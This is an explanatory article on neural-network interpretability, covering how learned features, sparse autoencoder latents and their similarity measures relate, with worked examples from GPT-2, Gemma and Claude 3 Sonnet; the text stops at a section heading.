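# How learned features relate to one another in neural networks

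## What a feature is and what it means for two features to be related

A neural network turns its input into lists of numbers, layer by layer, and computes its output from the last of them. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to find out what those numbers represent. Its usual unit of analysis is the feature, a property of the input or of the computation that the network itself represents, such as a text being in French or mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers now extract thousands of learned features from a single layer. Features with related meanings tend to lie near each other, to be active on the same texts and to affect one another, and some concepts seem to require several features at once. The significance of these patterns depends on what counts as a feature and which relation between features is meant.

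### Activation vectors and directions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each layer it computes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation vector. Many image models compute one for each patch of the image. An activation vector with n numbers is a point in n-dimensional space, and n is commonly in the thousands.

The obvious way to read the list is one number, or neuron, at a time, and sometimes this works. Some neurons in image models, for example, are recognisable curve detectors. But such clean neurons seem rare in large language models, as Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) observed in *Toy Models of Superposition*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic that gave the field much of its vocabulary. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things.

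People found learned directions across many neurons more coherent than single neurons in three experiments with 481 participants and two image networks (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024, *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*). Participants saw nine images that strongly activated either a single neuron or a learned direction in the same layer, and chose which of two new images belonged with the nine. The advantage of directions over neurons grew in deeper layers.

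The linear representation hypothesis turns this into a general claim: features correspond to directions, and an activation vector is approximately the sum of the directions of the active features, each weighted by its strength. In symbols,

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

where x is the activation vector, dᵢ the direction of feature i and fᵢ its strength. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) adds the usual further condition that only a few strengths differ from zero on any one input. The hypothesis makes only the step from strengths to vector linear. The strengths themselves may depend on the text in very complicated ways.

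The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, vectors that stand for single words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen". This evidence is weaker than its fame suggests. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that one popular set of embeddings solved 75% of such analogies on one test but under 30% on a larger one. Results also depend on the choice of feature. In a model trained on moves of the board game Othello, a linear probe (a classifier that reads along a direction) distinguished black stones from white with only 62–75% accuracy, while a probe for "mine or yours" reached 99%.

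Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, that all features are directions, from a weak version, that some are. The strong version has counterexamples, because the language models GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B place the days of the week around a circle. The weak version is hard to falsify, because success with one feature in one model does not guarantee success with another feature or model. The hypothesis is still a useful approximation, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, also treats it as one.

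### Superposition and interference

An n-dimensional space has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that can be nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n. In superposition, a network represents more features than the space has dimensions, so their directions overlap.

Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition by training a tiny network to compress five features of unequal importance into two numbers and then reconstruct them. When the features were active most of the time, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity, meaning each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four features as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% sparsity, it represented all five in a pentagon. The network could represent more features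 as sparsity increased because overlap does little harm when features are rarely active together.

Overlap between feature directions does some harm. For example, suppose a two-dimensional activation space has three feature directions of length one: A at 0 degrees, B at 30 and C at 90. If only B is active, at strength 2, the activation vector is (1.73, 1.0). The simplest way to read a feature is to project this vector onto the feature's direction, which multiplies B's strength by the cosine of the angle between B and that direction.

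- A reader of B registers 2.
- A reader of A registers 2 × cos 30° = 1.73, although A is absent.
- A reader of C registers 2 × cos 60° = 1.0, although C is absent.

The false readings of A and C are interference, which is what one active feature contributes to the reading of another because their directions overlap.

A network can limit these false readings in two ways. It can apply a threshold of 1.2, which would silence the false reading of C but not that of A. It can also tilt the reader of A to −60 degrees, at a right angle to B, and double its length so that one unit of A still registers as 1. B then contributes nothing to the reading of A, but one unit of C lowers it by 1.73. No tilt can remove the effects of both B and C, because no direction in the plane is at right angles to both.

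With more dimensions the tilting works much better. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) point out that a feature's direction must be nearly at right angles to the readers of other features, but not necessarily to the other features themselves. Two features can therefore point almost the same way and still be readable separately. To store m features of which at most k are active at once, a layer with linear readers needs on the order of k² log m dimensions, and the paper's lower bound is only slightly smaller. Non-linear decoding could work with about k log(m/k). The number of dimensions needed therefore grows slowly as features are added, but much faster as more of them are active together.

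### The sparse autoencoder

The example also has a second problem. The vector (1.73, 1.0) could be 2 units of B or 1.73 units of A plus 1.0 of C, and nobody can tell which from the vector alone. If features are rarely active, one active feature is more likely than two. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) automatically favors the explanation with fewer active features, without anyone supplying the directions in advance.

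An SAE is a small network trained on the activation vectors of a larger one. Its encoder converts an activation vector into a long list of strengths, one for each learned unit, or latent. Each latent has its own reading vector, and the encoder sets most strengths to zero, either by cutting off negative values or by keeping only the largest ones. The decoder multiplies each remaining strength by that latent's decoder direction, then adds the results and a constant vector to rebuild the original activation vector. The latents together make up the dictionary.

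Training adjusts encoder and decoder to minimise a loss. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, write it as

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀

where x̂ is the rebuilt vector. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty: ‖f‖₀ counts the active latents, and the researcher sets λ to decide how much each costs. (Because a count gives gradient descent nothing to follow, many implementations penalise the sum of the strengths instead.) In the example both descriptions rebuild the vector perfectly, but "B alone" has one active latent against two, so the penalty favours it. For a sense of scale, one dictionary that Li and colleagues studied, for a middle layer of Google's small model Gemma-2-2b, has about 16,000 latents, of which 41 are active on average.

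A latent's encoder and decoder do different jobs, and in practice their vectors often point in different directions. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports an average cosine of 0.57 between a latent's encoder vector and its decoder direction, where 1 would mean that they point the same way. The two differ most for latents with close neighbours, as one would expect if the encoder has to avoid interference. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes latents that have the right decoder directions but almost never fire, because other latents are selected instead. Finding a direction for a concept in the dictionary therefore doesn't prove that any latent detects the concept.

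### Latents and features

*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a latent, which is part of the SAE, from a feature, which belongs to the network under study. Much of the literature does not make this distinction. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) finds that "feature" is used for neurons, directions, dictionary elements and the nodes of circuits.

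No definition of a feature satisfies everyone. Elhage and colleagues considered three. The first, any function of the input, would count arbitrary mixtures such as cat-plus-car as features. The second, a property that people understand, excludes anything a network has discovered that people have not. They tentatively settled on the third, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, but acknowledged that this definition is slightly circular.

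*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) shows that two SAE training runs can give different dictionaries for the same network, so at least some latents must reflect the run as well as the network. The usual training also doesn't limit how similar two latents can become. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) warns that this can produce latents that each make sense alone but have no clear boundary between them. So when two latents lie close together, the network may have two related features there, or the SAE may have learned one feature twice.

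### Meaning by association

The idea that a concept gets its meaning from its connections is much older than SAEs. In a semantic network, concepts are nodes and associations are links. According to Davies (1998), the cognitive scientist Ross Quillian's 1968 model defines a concept's full meaning as all the nodes reachable from it. To compare two words, Quillian's program spread activation from both until the searches met, then put the connecting path into words. Given "plant" and "live", it returned "A plant is a live structure".

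Collins and Loftus (1975), in *A Spreading-Activation Theory of Semantic Processing*, extended this into an account of human memory and applied it to experiments on categorisation and sentence verification. Links vary in strength. In the example from *Spreading activation in nonverbal memory networks*, raspberry has a strong link to blackberry and a weaker one to orange. Activation passes from each node to its neighbours, and then to their neighbours.

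In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) represented each concept as a pattern of activity over many units instead of a single node, with each unit taking part in many concepts. Similar concepts have similar patterns, so a network that learns that chimpanzees like onions automatically generalizes this to gorillas. The same spillover is harmful when the items are unrelated, and Hinton and colleagues already called it interference. They presented distributed patterns as a way of implementing semantic networks, and conceded that distributed patterns and local nodes are hard to tell apart once activation spreads, because in both cases one concept activates many units. The difference they still saw was that a local node gives the theorist a single thing to name. An SAE is an attempt to recover such nameable parts from a distributed pattern.

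### Three kinds of relation

Psychologists have long been able to choose between network and vector models of memory. Network models measure similarity by the links between concepts, and vector models measure it by distance or angle, as *Knowledge Representations Derived From Semantic Fluency Data* explains. Research on learned features uses both approaches and can mean at least three things by "related".

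Closeness of direction depends only on the vectors, so a researcher can compute it from the dictionary without running the network. Co-activation, or firing together, depends on the data. Two latents may be active on the same tokens in legal documents but rarely in recipes. Influence depends on the network's computation, and to establish it a researcher has to intervene by changing one feature and checking whether another changes.

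None of these relations guarantees the others. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that two latents can have the same decoder direction and never fire together, even when the SAE reconstructs every activation vector perfectly. This happens if one latent fires on half of a feature's occurrences and the other latent fires on the rest. They also prove that two latents with decoder directions at right angles can have perfectly proportional activations. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) notes that two features can jointly switch on a later feature even if neither points in a similar direction to it.

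Direction and firing are more closely related in real dictionaries than in these constructions. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) compared two small dictionaries for GPT-2 and found that, for pairs of features with a cosine above 0.5, similarity of direction explained most of the variation in how similarly they fired (R² = 0.87). This is good reason to use direction as an easily computed proxy for co-activation among close pairs. The result does not cover the many pairs that are further apart, or how features influence each other at any distance.

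### Four readings of one claim

Researchers often say that one feature cannot represent a complex concept alone. The sentence covers four distinct claims, and each needs its own evidence.

The network might represent a concept as one feature while the SAE's dictionary divides it among several latents. This can happen through feature splitting, where narrow latents replace a broad one, or absorption, where a general latent doesn't activate on some inputs because a more specific latent has taken over its content. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) makes this kind of claim about image models. Changing the dictionary while keeping the network fixed tests for this. If the divisions between latents change, they came from the dictionary rather than the network.

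Another possibility is that the concept itself has parts. "Einstein" might be a sum of physicist, German and famous, each of which is also part of other concepts. Some support comes from "meta-SAEs", which are SAEs trained on the decoder directions of another SAE. Li and colleagues cite work by Bussmann and others that used meta-SAEs to break latents down into more basic ones. To support this reading, a researcher has to show that the parts also appear in other concepts and that combining them reconstructs the original concept.

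The days of the week are a different case because their activation vectors form a circle, and interventions show that the network uses this shape. A single direction can express only more or less of something, whereas a circle takes two coordinates. Neither coordinate has to mean anything by itself, so the concept needs several dimensions without being a sum of meaningful parts.

The most radical of the four readings is Quillian's, that a feature has meaning only through its links to other features. This conflicts with what Elhage and colleagues call decomposability, the assumption that one can understand each feature without knowing the values of the others. One version of Quillian's reading is trivial: every feature affects the output through whatever comes after it, as does any part of any machine. The more interesting version predicts that a feature will have different effects depending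 on which others are active, and only interventions in varied contexts can test that. A map of close directions can't test it, and neither can a latent for dogs that misses poodles, because that would be unsurprising under any of the four readings.

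## Measuring how near two features are

Comparing closeness in direction, co-activation and effect on the output requires a numerical measure of each. Researchers compute these measures for pairs of latents, because they can observe latents but not the features themselves. The results describe features only to the extent that the latents match them.

### Three cosines

Suvorikova and colleagues define three measures that share one form. Write hⱼ for the strength of latent j on a given token and dⱼ for its decoder direction, scaled to length one. (If the original direction had another length, hⱼ takes up the difference, so the latent still adds the same vector hⱼdⱼ.)

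Decoder similarity is the cosine of the angle between two decoder directions. For vectors of length one, it is the dot product dⱼ·dₖ, which ranges from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for identical ones.

Co-activation compares the strengths of two latents over many tokens:

ρ = E[hⱼhₖ] / √(E[hⱼ²] E[hₖ²])

where E is the average over tokens. Suppose latent j has strengths (2, 0, 1, 0, 0) on five tokens and latent k has (1, 0, 2, 0, 0). The products are 2, 0, 2, 0 and 0, which average 0.8. The squared strengths average 1 for each latent, so the co-activation is 0.8. It can't be negative, because strengths can't.

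Unlike an ordinary correlation, this formula doesn't subtract each latent's average strength first. The correlation in the example would be 0.69. The difference matters most for latents that fire often. Two unrelated latents that each fire on half of all tokens, always at the same strength, have a co-activation of 0.5 by chance, but this falls to 0.001 if each fires on one token in a thousand.

Causal similarity compares what happens to the output when a researcher removes each latent. Let F be the part of the network that turns the activation vector x into an output, such as the scores of all possible next tokens. Removing latent j changes the output by

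eⱼ = F(x − hⱼdⱼ) − F(x)

and causal similarity is E[eⱼ·eₖ] / √(E‖eⱼ‖² E‖eₖ‖²). This is again a cosine, now between two long lists of output changes. A high value means that the two latents have similar effects on the same tokens. It doesn't mean that one latent influences the other. Two latents at the same layer and token can't influence each other at all, but both may raise the score of the same next word.

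### How direction and firing can disagree completely

To prove that neither direction nor firing determines the other, Suvorikova and colleagues use two small constructions.

In one example, the network uses a single direction g at varying strength z. Latent j fires when z is at most 2, latent k fires when z is above 2, and both have g as their decoder direction. Their decoder similarity is therefore 1, but their co-activation is 0 because they never fire together.

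Suppose every activation vector is z(g₁ + g₂), where g₁ and g₂ are at right angles. One latent has decoder direction g₁, the other has g₂, and both always fire with strength z. Their decoder similarity is 0 and their co-activation is 1.

In a trained SAE, we should expect near-identical directions that never fire together to be more common than perpendicular directions that always fire together. The sparsity penalty discourages the perpendicular pair because it needs two active latents where a single latent along g₁ + g₂ would do. The pair with the same direction has only one latent active at a time, so it adds no extra penalty.

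Feature splitting can produce pairs of latents that have the same direction but a co-activation well below 1. Suppose a broad latent in one dictionary corresponds to several narrower ones in another, all with the same direction and none firing together. Each narrow latent's co-activation with the broad one is then the square root of its share of the broad latent's total squared activation. With four equal parts, this gives 0.5. A researcher who saw only that value might conclude that the latents were half related, even though the narrow latent fires only when the broad one does.

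### From direction and firing to effect

Direction and firing together determine causal similarity in one simple case. Suppose the output responds linearly to the activation vector, so that one fixed matrix J, the Jacobian, gives the change in each output per unit of change in each number of x. Removing latent j then changes the output by −hⱼJdⱼ. The dot product of two such changes is hⱼhₖ(Jdⱼ·Jdₖ). Only the strengths vary from token to token, so the rest comes out of the average, and

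causal similarity = ρ × cos(Jdⱼ, Jdₖ).

The second factor is the cosine between the two directions after the network has transformed them, which can differ a lot from the decoder cosine. For example, dⱼ = (1, 0) and dₖ = (0.1, 0.995) have a decoder cosine of 0.1. If J shrinks the second coordinate to about 17% of its size, the cosine between the transformed directions is 0.5. With the co-activation of 0.8 from the earlier example, the causal similarity is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, four times the decoder cosine.

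Nearly identical directions can have opposite effects. Suvorikova and colleagues construct two latents that share a large component that doesn't affect the output and differ in a small component that does. If the shared component has length 1 and the small component is +0.1 for one latent and −0.1 for the other, their decoder cosine is 0.98 and their transformed cosine is −1.

Since no cosine exceeds 1, causal similarity in the linear case can't exceed co-activation. In any network, linear or not, two latents that never fire together have a causal similarity of zero, because on every token at least one of the two output changes is zero. This is true even if they have the same effect, as when one latent raises the score of "Paris" in travel writing and the other does so in histories of the French Revolution. Comparing Jdⱼ with Jdₖ directly, without co-activation, shows whether two latents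 have the same effect.

Real networks are nonlinear, so the Jacobian varies from token to token. The upper limit then becomes a weighted version of co-activation, in which tokens where the latents have larger effects count for more. Averaging can also hide a pattern, because two latents whose effects agree in half of all contexts and oppose each other in the other half may get a causal similarity near zero.

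Removing a whole latent can also be too large a change for a linear estimate. Suvorikova and colleagues give the example F(z) = z + Kz³. Its slope at zero is 1, so the linear estimate for removing one unit is −1. The true change is −(1 + K), or −11 when K = 10. They prove an upper bound on the error that depends on the curvature of F along the whole path of the removal and grows with the latents' strengths. If a researcher removes only a fraction of each latent, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to that fraction, so partial removal is a practical way to check whether the simple formula applies.

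### Counting shared firings

Many studies ignore strength and record only whether a latent fired. Li and colleagues did this for Gemma-2-2b. They divided 50,000 documents into blocks of 256 tokens, using at most four blocks per document, and counted a latent as firing in a block if its strength exceeded 1 on any token.

Two latents then give four counts: m₁₁ blocks where both fire, m₁₀ and m₀₁ where only one does, and m₀₀ where neither does. The phi coefficient is

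φ = (m₁₁m₀₀ − m₁₀m₀₁) / √(n₁(N − n₁)n₂(N − n₂))

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of blocks in which each latent fires and N is the total. It is the ordinary correlation between two yes/no variables. Jaccard similarity divides the shared blocks by the blocks where at least one latent fires, m₁₁/(n₁ + n₂ − m₁₁). Dice divides twice the shared blocks by n₁ + n₂. It always ranks pairs in the same order as Jaccard. The overlap coefficient divides the shared blocks by the smaller of n₁ and n₂, and simple matching is the share of all blocks on which the two latents agree, including the blocks where both are silent.

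The table works these out for 1,000 blocks in which one latent fires 40 times and the other 50 times.

| Shared blocks | Phi | Jaccard | Dice | Overlap | Simple matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (never together) | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.91 |
| 2 (expected by chance) | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.91 |
| 20 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| 40 (one inside the other) | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

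Simple matching is nearly useless for sparse latents. It gives a score of 0.91 to a pair that never fires together, because both latents are inactive most of the time. Of the five measures, only phi has a built-in correction for chance.

None of these measures works well when one latent is broad and the other narrow. Suppose a poodle latent fires in 10 blocks, all of them among the 400 where a dog latent fires. Phi is 0.12 and Jaccard is 0.025, which suggests almost no relation. Overlap is 1, but it would also be 1 if the poodle latent fired in only one block and the dog latent happened to be active there. For pairs like this, the two one-way shares (all poodle blocks are dog blocks, and 2.5% of dog blocks are poodle blocks) are more informative than any single number.

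Block length also affects the measurement. A latent for "New" and a latent for "York" might never fire on the same token but almost always fire in the same block. Their token-level co-activation would then be zero, while their phi over blocks would be high. Both results are valid, but a study of shared topics needs longer blocks than a study of what the network represents at one moment.

Li and colleagues grouped latents into "lobes" by co-occurrence and found that phi gave the groups that best matched the geometry of the decoder directions. This is a good reason to use phi when studying geometry, but it doesn't show that phi is the best measure of co-occurrence in general, because the test was agreement with geometry.

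### How much similarity chance produces

A cosine of 0.1 is well above chance in a space with thousands of dimensions, though it would be negligible in the plane. The cosine between a random unit vector and a fixed direction is the vector's coordinate along that direction. The squares of the vector's d coordinates add up to 1, so each averages 1/d, and the cosine has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√d. This is about 0.036 for 768 dimensions, the width of GPT-2 small. For 2,304 dimensions it is about 0.02, which puts a cosine of 0.1 almost five standard deviations from zero.

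Among 16,000 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the one closest to a given direction will typically have a cosine of about 0.08 with it. A researcher who reports a latent's nearest neighbour should therefore compare its cosine with 0.08, not with the 0.02 typical of a single random pair.

Even this baseline makes close pairs in real dictionaries look more unusual than they are, because it assumes that directions are spread evenly over the whole space. If they all lay within a 100-dimensional subspace, the standard deviation of their cosine similarities would be 0.1. An alternative is to compare close pairs with random pairs from the same dictionary, as Li and colleagues did for phi by pairing each latent with another drawn at random.

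Two latents can also be more similar than chance without representing the same thing. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* describes a latent for the phrase "make sure" in a GPT-2 dictionary of 1,536 latents. The closest latents in a dictionary half that size had cosines around 0.3, about eight standard deviations above chance, but none of them represented the phrase. By contrast, a pair with a cosine of 0.99 fired strongly on the same inputs and raised the scores of similar tokens. To separate new latents from familiar ones, the paper used a cutoff of 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma 2, after exploring the data for each. A cutoff for one model therefore doesn't carry over to another, and a cosine of 0.5 means little without a comparison from the same dictionaries.

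### What counts as a right angle

The decoder cosine relies on the ordinary angle between two vectors, which depends partly on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. A language model scores each token in its vocabulary by taking the dot product of the last activation vector with that token's vector in the unembedding matrix. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) proves that an invertible change of coordinates leaves the predictions unchanged as long as the unembedding matrix changes to compensate. For example, keeping the direction (1, 0) fixed and moving (0, 1) to (1, 1) reduces the angle between them from 90 to 45 degrees without affecting the model's predictions.

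Park, Choe and Veitch proposed a way to fix the angles by reference to concepts. Two concepts are causally separable if one can change without the other. A word can change from English to French, for example, without changing from male to female. Their causal inner product is a replacement for the dot product under which separable concepts come out at right angles, as *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) explains. The formula, which *Concepts Whisper* (2026) credits to them, is

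⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀΣ⁻¹v

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors, a record of how much they vary in each direction. Dividing by it gives less weight to directions in which the whole vocabulary varies a lot.

Suppose the vocabulary vectors have a variance of 4 along the first axis and 1 along the second. The vectors (2, 1) and (2, −1) have an ordinary cosine of 0.6, or an angle of about 53 degrees. Their causal inner product is (2 × 2)/4 − (1 × 1)/1 = 0, so under it they are at right angles. Whitening gives the same result: we stretch the space until the vocabulary varies equally in all directions, then measure ordinary angles. A change of coordinates changes both the vectors and Σ, and these changes cancel, so the causal inner product stays the same.

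Decoder directions are directions in activation space, not unembedding vectors, so their formula multiplies by Σ instead of dividing by it. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) shows that the length of an activation direction λ under this formula is proportional to the ordinary length of Cλ, where each row of C is a token's vector minus the average token vector. When these are unembedding vectors, Cλ lists how much a step along λ changes each token's score relative to the average token, and only these relative changes affect the model's predictions.

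At the last layer, the causal inner product and the transformed cosine of Suvorikova and colleagues are nearly the same idea. Replacing J with C in cos(Jdⱼ, Jdₖ) gives the causal version of the decoder cosine. Both measures compare two directions by how they change the predictions rather than by how similar the directions themselves are.

Evidence that whitening helps in practice is mixed. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) reports that an autoencoder trained on an unembedding matrix yielded no coherent features unless the matrix was whitened first, though this judgement was based on reading examples. *Concepts Whisper* tested a whitening-based method for transferring concept directions between spaces and found no benefit across 17 models and four language pairs (p = 0.95). These results concern different tasks, so they don't contradict each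 other, but they give little support for whitening everything by default.

The correction is also limited because the unembedding matrix describes only the last step of the network. For an SAE in a middle layer, several non-linear layers lie between a decoder direction and the scores, and Σ contains no information about them. Whitening the activation vectors before training an SAE can also change the dictionary it learns, even though the model's predictions stay the same, because the training loss measures error by ordinary distance, which depends on the coordinates.

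### Where the measures agree and where they part

The close fit between direction and firing in GPT-2, with an R² of 0.87 above a cosine of 0.5, was measured between a dictionary of 768 latents and one of 1,536. Many of the closest pairs across two dictionaries are the same feature learned twice, so they should fire alike. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* used the result to justify matching latents by direction, which takes less computation than comparing their firing. The result is weaker evidence that direction predicts firing for distinct but related latents within one dictionary, such as one for dogs and one for wolves.

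Li and colleagues provide some evidence for that case. Within a single dictionary, pairs of latents with closer directions had higher phi coefficients than random pairs. The effect was clear at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b and weaker at layer 0, where many latents respond to a single token. So how well direction stands in for co-occurrence depends on the layer.

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, an audit from July 2026, tested whether the latent closest to a known feature fires when that feature is present. It used a toy network that compressed 32 artificial features into 8 dimensions and kept 22 of the features. For each of the 22, the audit found the closest of 128 decoder directions, presented the feature alone 500 times, and checked whether the latent with that direction ever fired.

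In a well-trained SAE, 2 of the 22 matched latents never fired, although both had cosines above 0.9999. In a deliberately poor SAE, 17 of 22 never fired. The paper's headline claim that up to 77% of features that passed a cosine of 0.90 had such inert matches overstates this result. The 77% is 17 out of all 22 pairs, and the paper identifies only one of the 17 as having passed. In a rerun under stricter controls, 3 of the 18 matches that passed in the poor SAE never fired, and the good SAE again had 2 of 22 that never fired.

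The near-perfect cosines arose because the toy network had placed some features in pairs pointing in opposite directions, and the SAE had learned one latent for both features in a pair. An SAE latent can't have negative strength, so it fired for one feature and not the other. The audit matched features to latents by the absolute value of the cosine, which is common practice. With the sign included, the cosine for the feature that didn't fire the latent is close to −1, so it would not count as a match. All five inert cases in the rerun were of this kind. Only one further case, at a cosine of 0.92, had no opposite partner, and whether it appeared depended on the software build.

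The audit is thus mainly an argument against ignoring signs, but it also shows that the same decoder direction was useless for detecting a feature and very effective at producing it. When the researcher forced the shared latents to negative strengths, the silent features' outputs rose by 143 to 310 times the average change in the other outputs.

The audit also includes a small check on GPT-2, using 83 concepts defined by hand-written prompts. Only 7 concepts had a latent with a cosine of at least 0.5, and 1 of those 7 latents never fired for its concept. Seven cases are too few to estimate how often such a latent fails to fire. Another latent was the closest match for 8 different concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law, with absolute cosines between 0.30 and 0.70. This suggests that the latent closest to a concept need not be related to it in meaning.

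Latents can also resemble each other in the text around their strong activations. Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles (2026), in *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs*, built a small graph for each of 2,048 latents from one layer of GPT-2. The nodes are the 30 tokens that occur most often near the latent's strong activations, and a link joins two tokens that occur near each other at least three times. Each node records how often its token occurs with the others, but not which token it is. The method replaces each node's number with a weighted average of its neighbours' numbers, and does this three times. It then compares two latents by how these numbers are distributed across their graphs. A method that scores how similar two graphs are is called a graph kernel.

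Groups from this kernel agreed with groups from decoder cosine about as much as chance would predict, scoring 0.002 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is identity. Latents for alphabetic tokens were the largest type in one of the kernel's ten groups, at 51.6% of the group, and in none of the groups from decoder cosine.

This doesn't show that the kernel found something important. Latents for punctuation and other symbols were the largest type in all ten cosine groups, so the overall purity of 0.754 is just the share of such latents in the sample. Putting every latent in a single group would give the same number. The kernel reached 0.760. A plain count of each latent's most frequent tokens did much better, with 0.854 overall and 0.749 for alphabetic groups. Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues therefore present the graphs as a complement to token counts. The text was also synthetic, consisting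 of about 79,000 tokens generated from templates. The experiment does show that decoder cosine can miss even a distinction as coarse as the one between letters and punctuation.

### What each measure can establish

| Measure | What a researcher needs | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder cosine | The dictionary alone | Two latents add similar vectors to the reconstruction | Whether and when either latent fires |
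| Co-activation, phi, Jaccard | A run of the network over a body of text | Two latents fire on the same tokens or passages of that text | Whether they do so in other text, and what effect they have |
| Transformed cosine | The Jacobian for chosen tokens | Small steps along the two directions change the output alike | The effect of large steps, and whether the latents ever fire |
| Causal similarity | Removing each latent and rerunning the rest of the network | Two latents have similar effects on the same tokens | Whether latents that fire at different times do the same job |
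| Causal inner product | The unembedding matrix | Closeness at the last layer that doesn't depend on coordinates | Closeness in earlier layers |

After computing a cosine, the useful check that takes the least compute is whether the latent fires when the concept is present. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* points out that this takes a single pass of examples through the encoder, and it would have caught every inert match in the toy network. A latent that passes may still fire for many other reasons, so the researcher also has to look at text in which the concept is absent.

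Removing latents one at a time can also miss their effects. If either of two latents is enough to produce an output, removing one leaves the output unchanged because the other still produces it. Each appears to have no effect until the researcher removes both.

Pairwise numbers can also miss a relation among three or more latents. Suppose two latents fire independently, each on half of all blocks, and a third fires exactly when only one of them does. Phi is zero for every pair, yet any two of the three determine the third. Suvorikova and colleagues match whole dictionaries using pairwise similarities, so their method can't recover such a relation either, and neither can matching latents between layers by cosine.

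## What maps of learned features show

A dictionary of 16,000 latents contains about 128 million pairs, too many to inspect one at a time. Researchers therefore look for patterns across all the similarities by listing a latent's nearest neighbours, sorting the dictionary into groups or flattening it into a two-dimensional picture. Latents with related meanings tend to end up together. It is less clear how much further structure there is, and whether it comes from the network or from the method used to make the map.

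### Neighbourhoods in Claude 3 Sonnet

The best-known neighbourhoods are in Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized Anthropic model from 2024. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs, with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents, on the model's middle layer. They measured how close two latents were by the cosine between their decoder directions.

"Scaling Monosemanticity" reports that the latents near the one for the Golden Gate Bridge included those for other places in San Francisco, such as Alcatraz and the Presidio. The latents for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite National Park were further away. Those for tourist destinations abroad, including the Médoc wine region in France and the Isle of Skye in Scotland, were further still.

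The neighbourhood of an immunology latent contains several distinct clusters. One covers weakened immune systems and merges gradually into specific diseases, such as colds and flu, on one side and into antibodies and then vaccines on another. A separate cluster covers immunity in the legal and social sense. It is well apart from the medical clusters but still in the same neighbourhood, so a shared word may be enough to bring two latents' directions somewhat closer.

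The latents near one for inner conflict do not form clean clusters. Latents for balancing trade-offs lie near latents for opposing principles and legal conflict, and all of these are some distance from latents for emotional struggle and guilt. The themes change gradually, so a researcher would have to choose where to draw any boundary between groups.

Templeton and colleagues picked these examples and judged relatedness by reading them, so the examples show that meaningful neighbourhoods exist but not how common they are. The maps also have gaps. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough when asked, but the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of them. The two larger dictionaries have a group of earthquake latents near the Golden Gate Bridge latent that the smallest one lacks. The number of latents for San Francisco also depends on the dictionary's size. A region of a map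 may therefore be empty only because the SAE missed something the network represents.

### Parallelograms

Li and colleagues measured how learned features are arranged in Gemma-2-2b at three scales, rather than relying on individual examples. At the smallest scale, they looked for parallelograms like the one that "man", "woman", "king" and "queen" are supposed to form. If a single direction turns a country into its capital, the step from Austria to Vienna should match the step from Switzerland to Bern. Four points form a parallelogram if the two steps have the same direction and length, and a trapezoid if they share only the direction.

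The search computed the difference between every pair of vectors and clustered the differences. Each cluster should correspond to one relation, but the results for decoder directions were mostly noise.

To find out why, Li and colleagues examined the network's own activation vectors in an early layer, using word pairs with known relations. The main variation in the differences between paired words' vectors mostly reflected how much longer one word's last token was than the other's, and had little to do with meaning.

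Differences in word length can hide a relation that two pairs of words share. Suppose one axis represents "capital of" and another represents word length. The step from Austria to Vienna is (3, −1), since Vienna is one letter shorter, and the step from Switzerland to Bern is (3, −7). The cosine between the two steps is only 0.66, although the relation is the same. Removing the length axis leaves (3, 0) in both cases, with a cosine of 1.

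Li and colleagues removed such distractors with linear discriminant analysis, which finds directions along which the data vary a lot between relations but little within each one. The clusters became much tighter, and the parallelograms and trapezoids much clearer. But the method uses the relation labels, so it can tighten clusters even in random data if there are enough dimensions. Measuring how much of the improvement is real would require testing on word pairs left out of the fit. The improvement was also in activation vectors, so it suggests why the search among latents failed but doesn't show that latents form parallelograms.

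### Lobes

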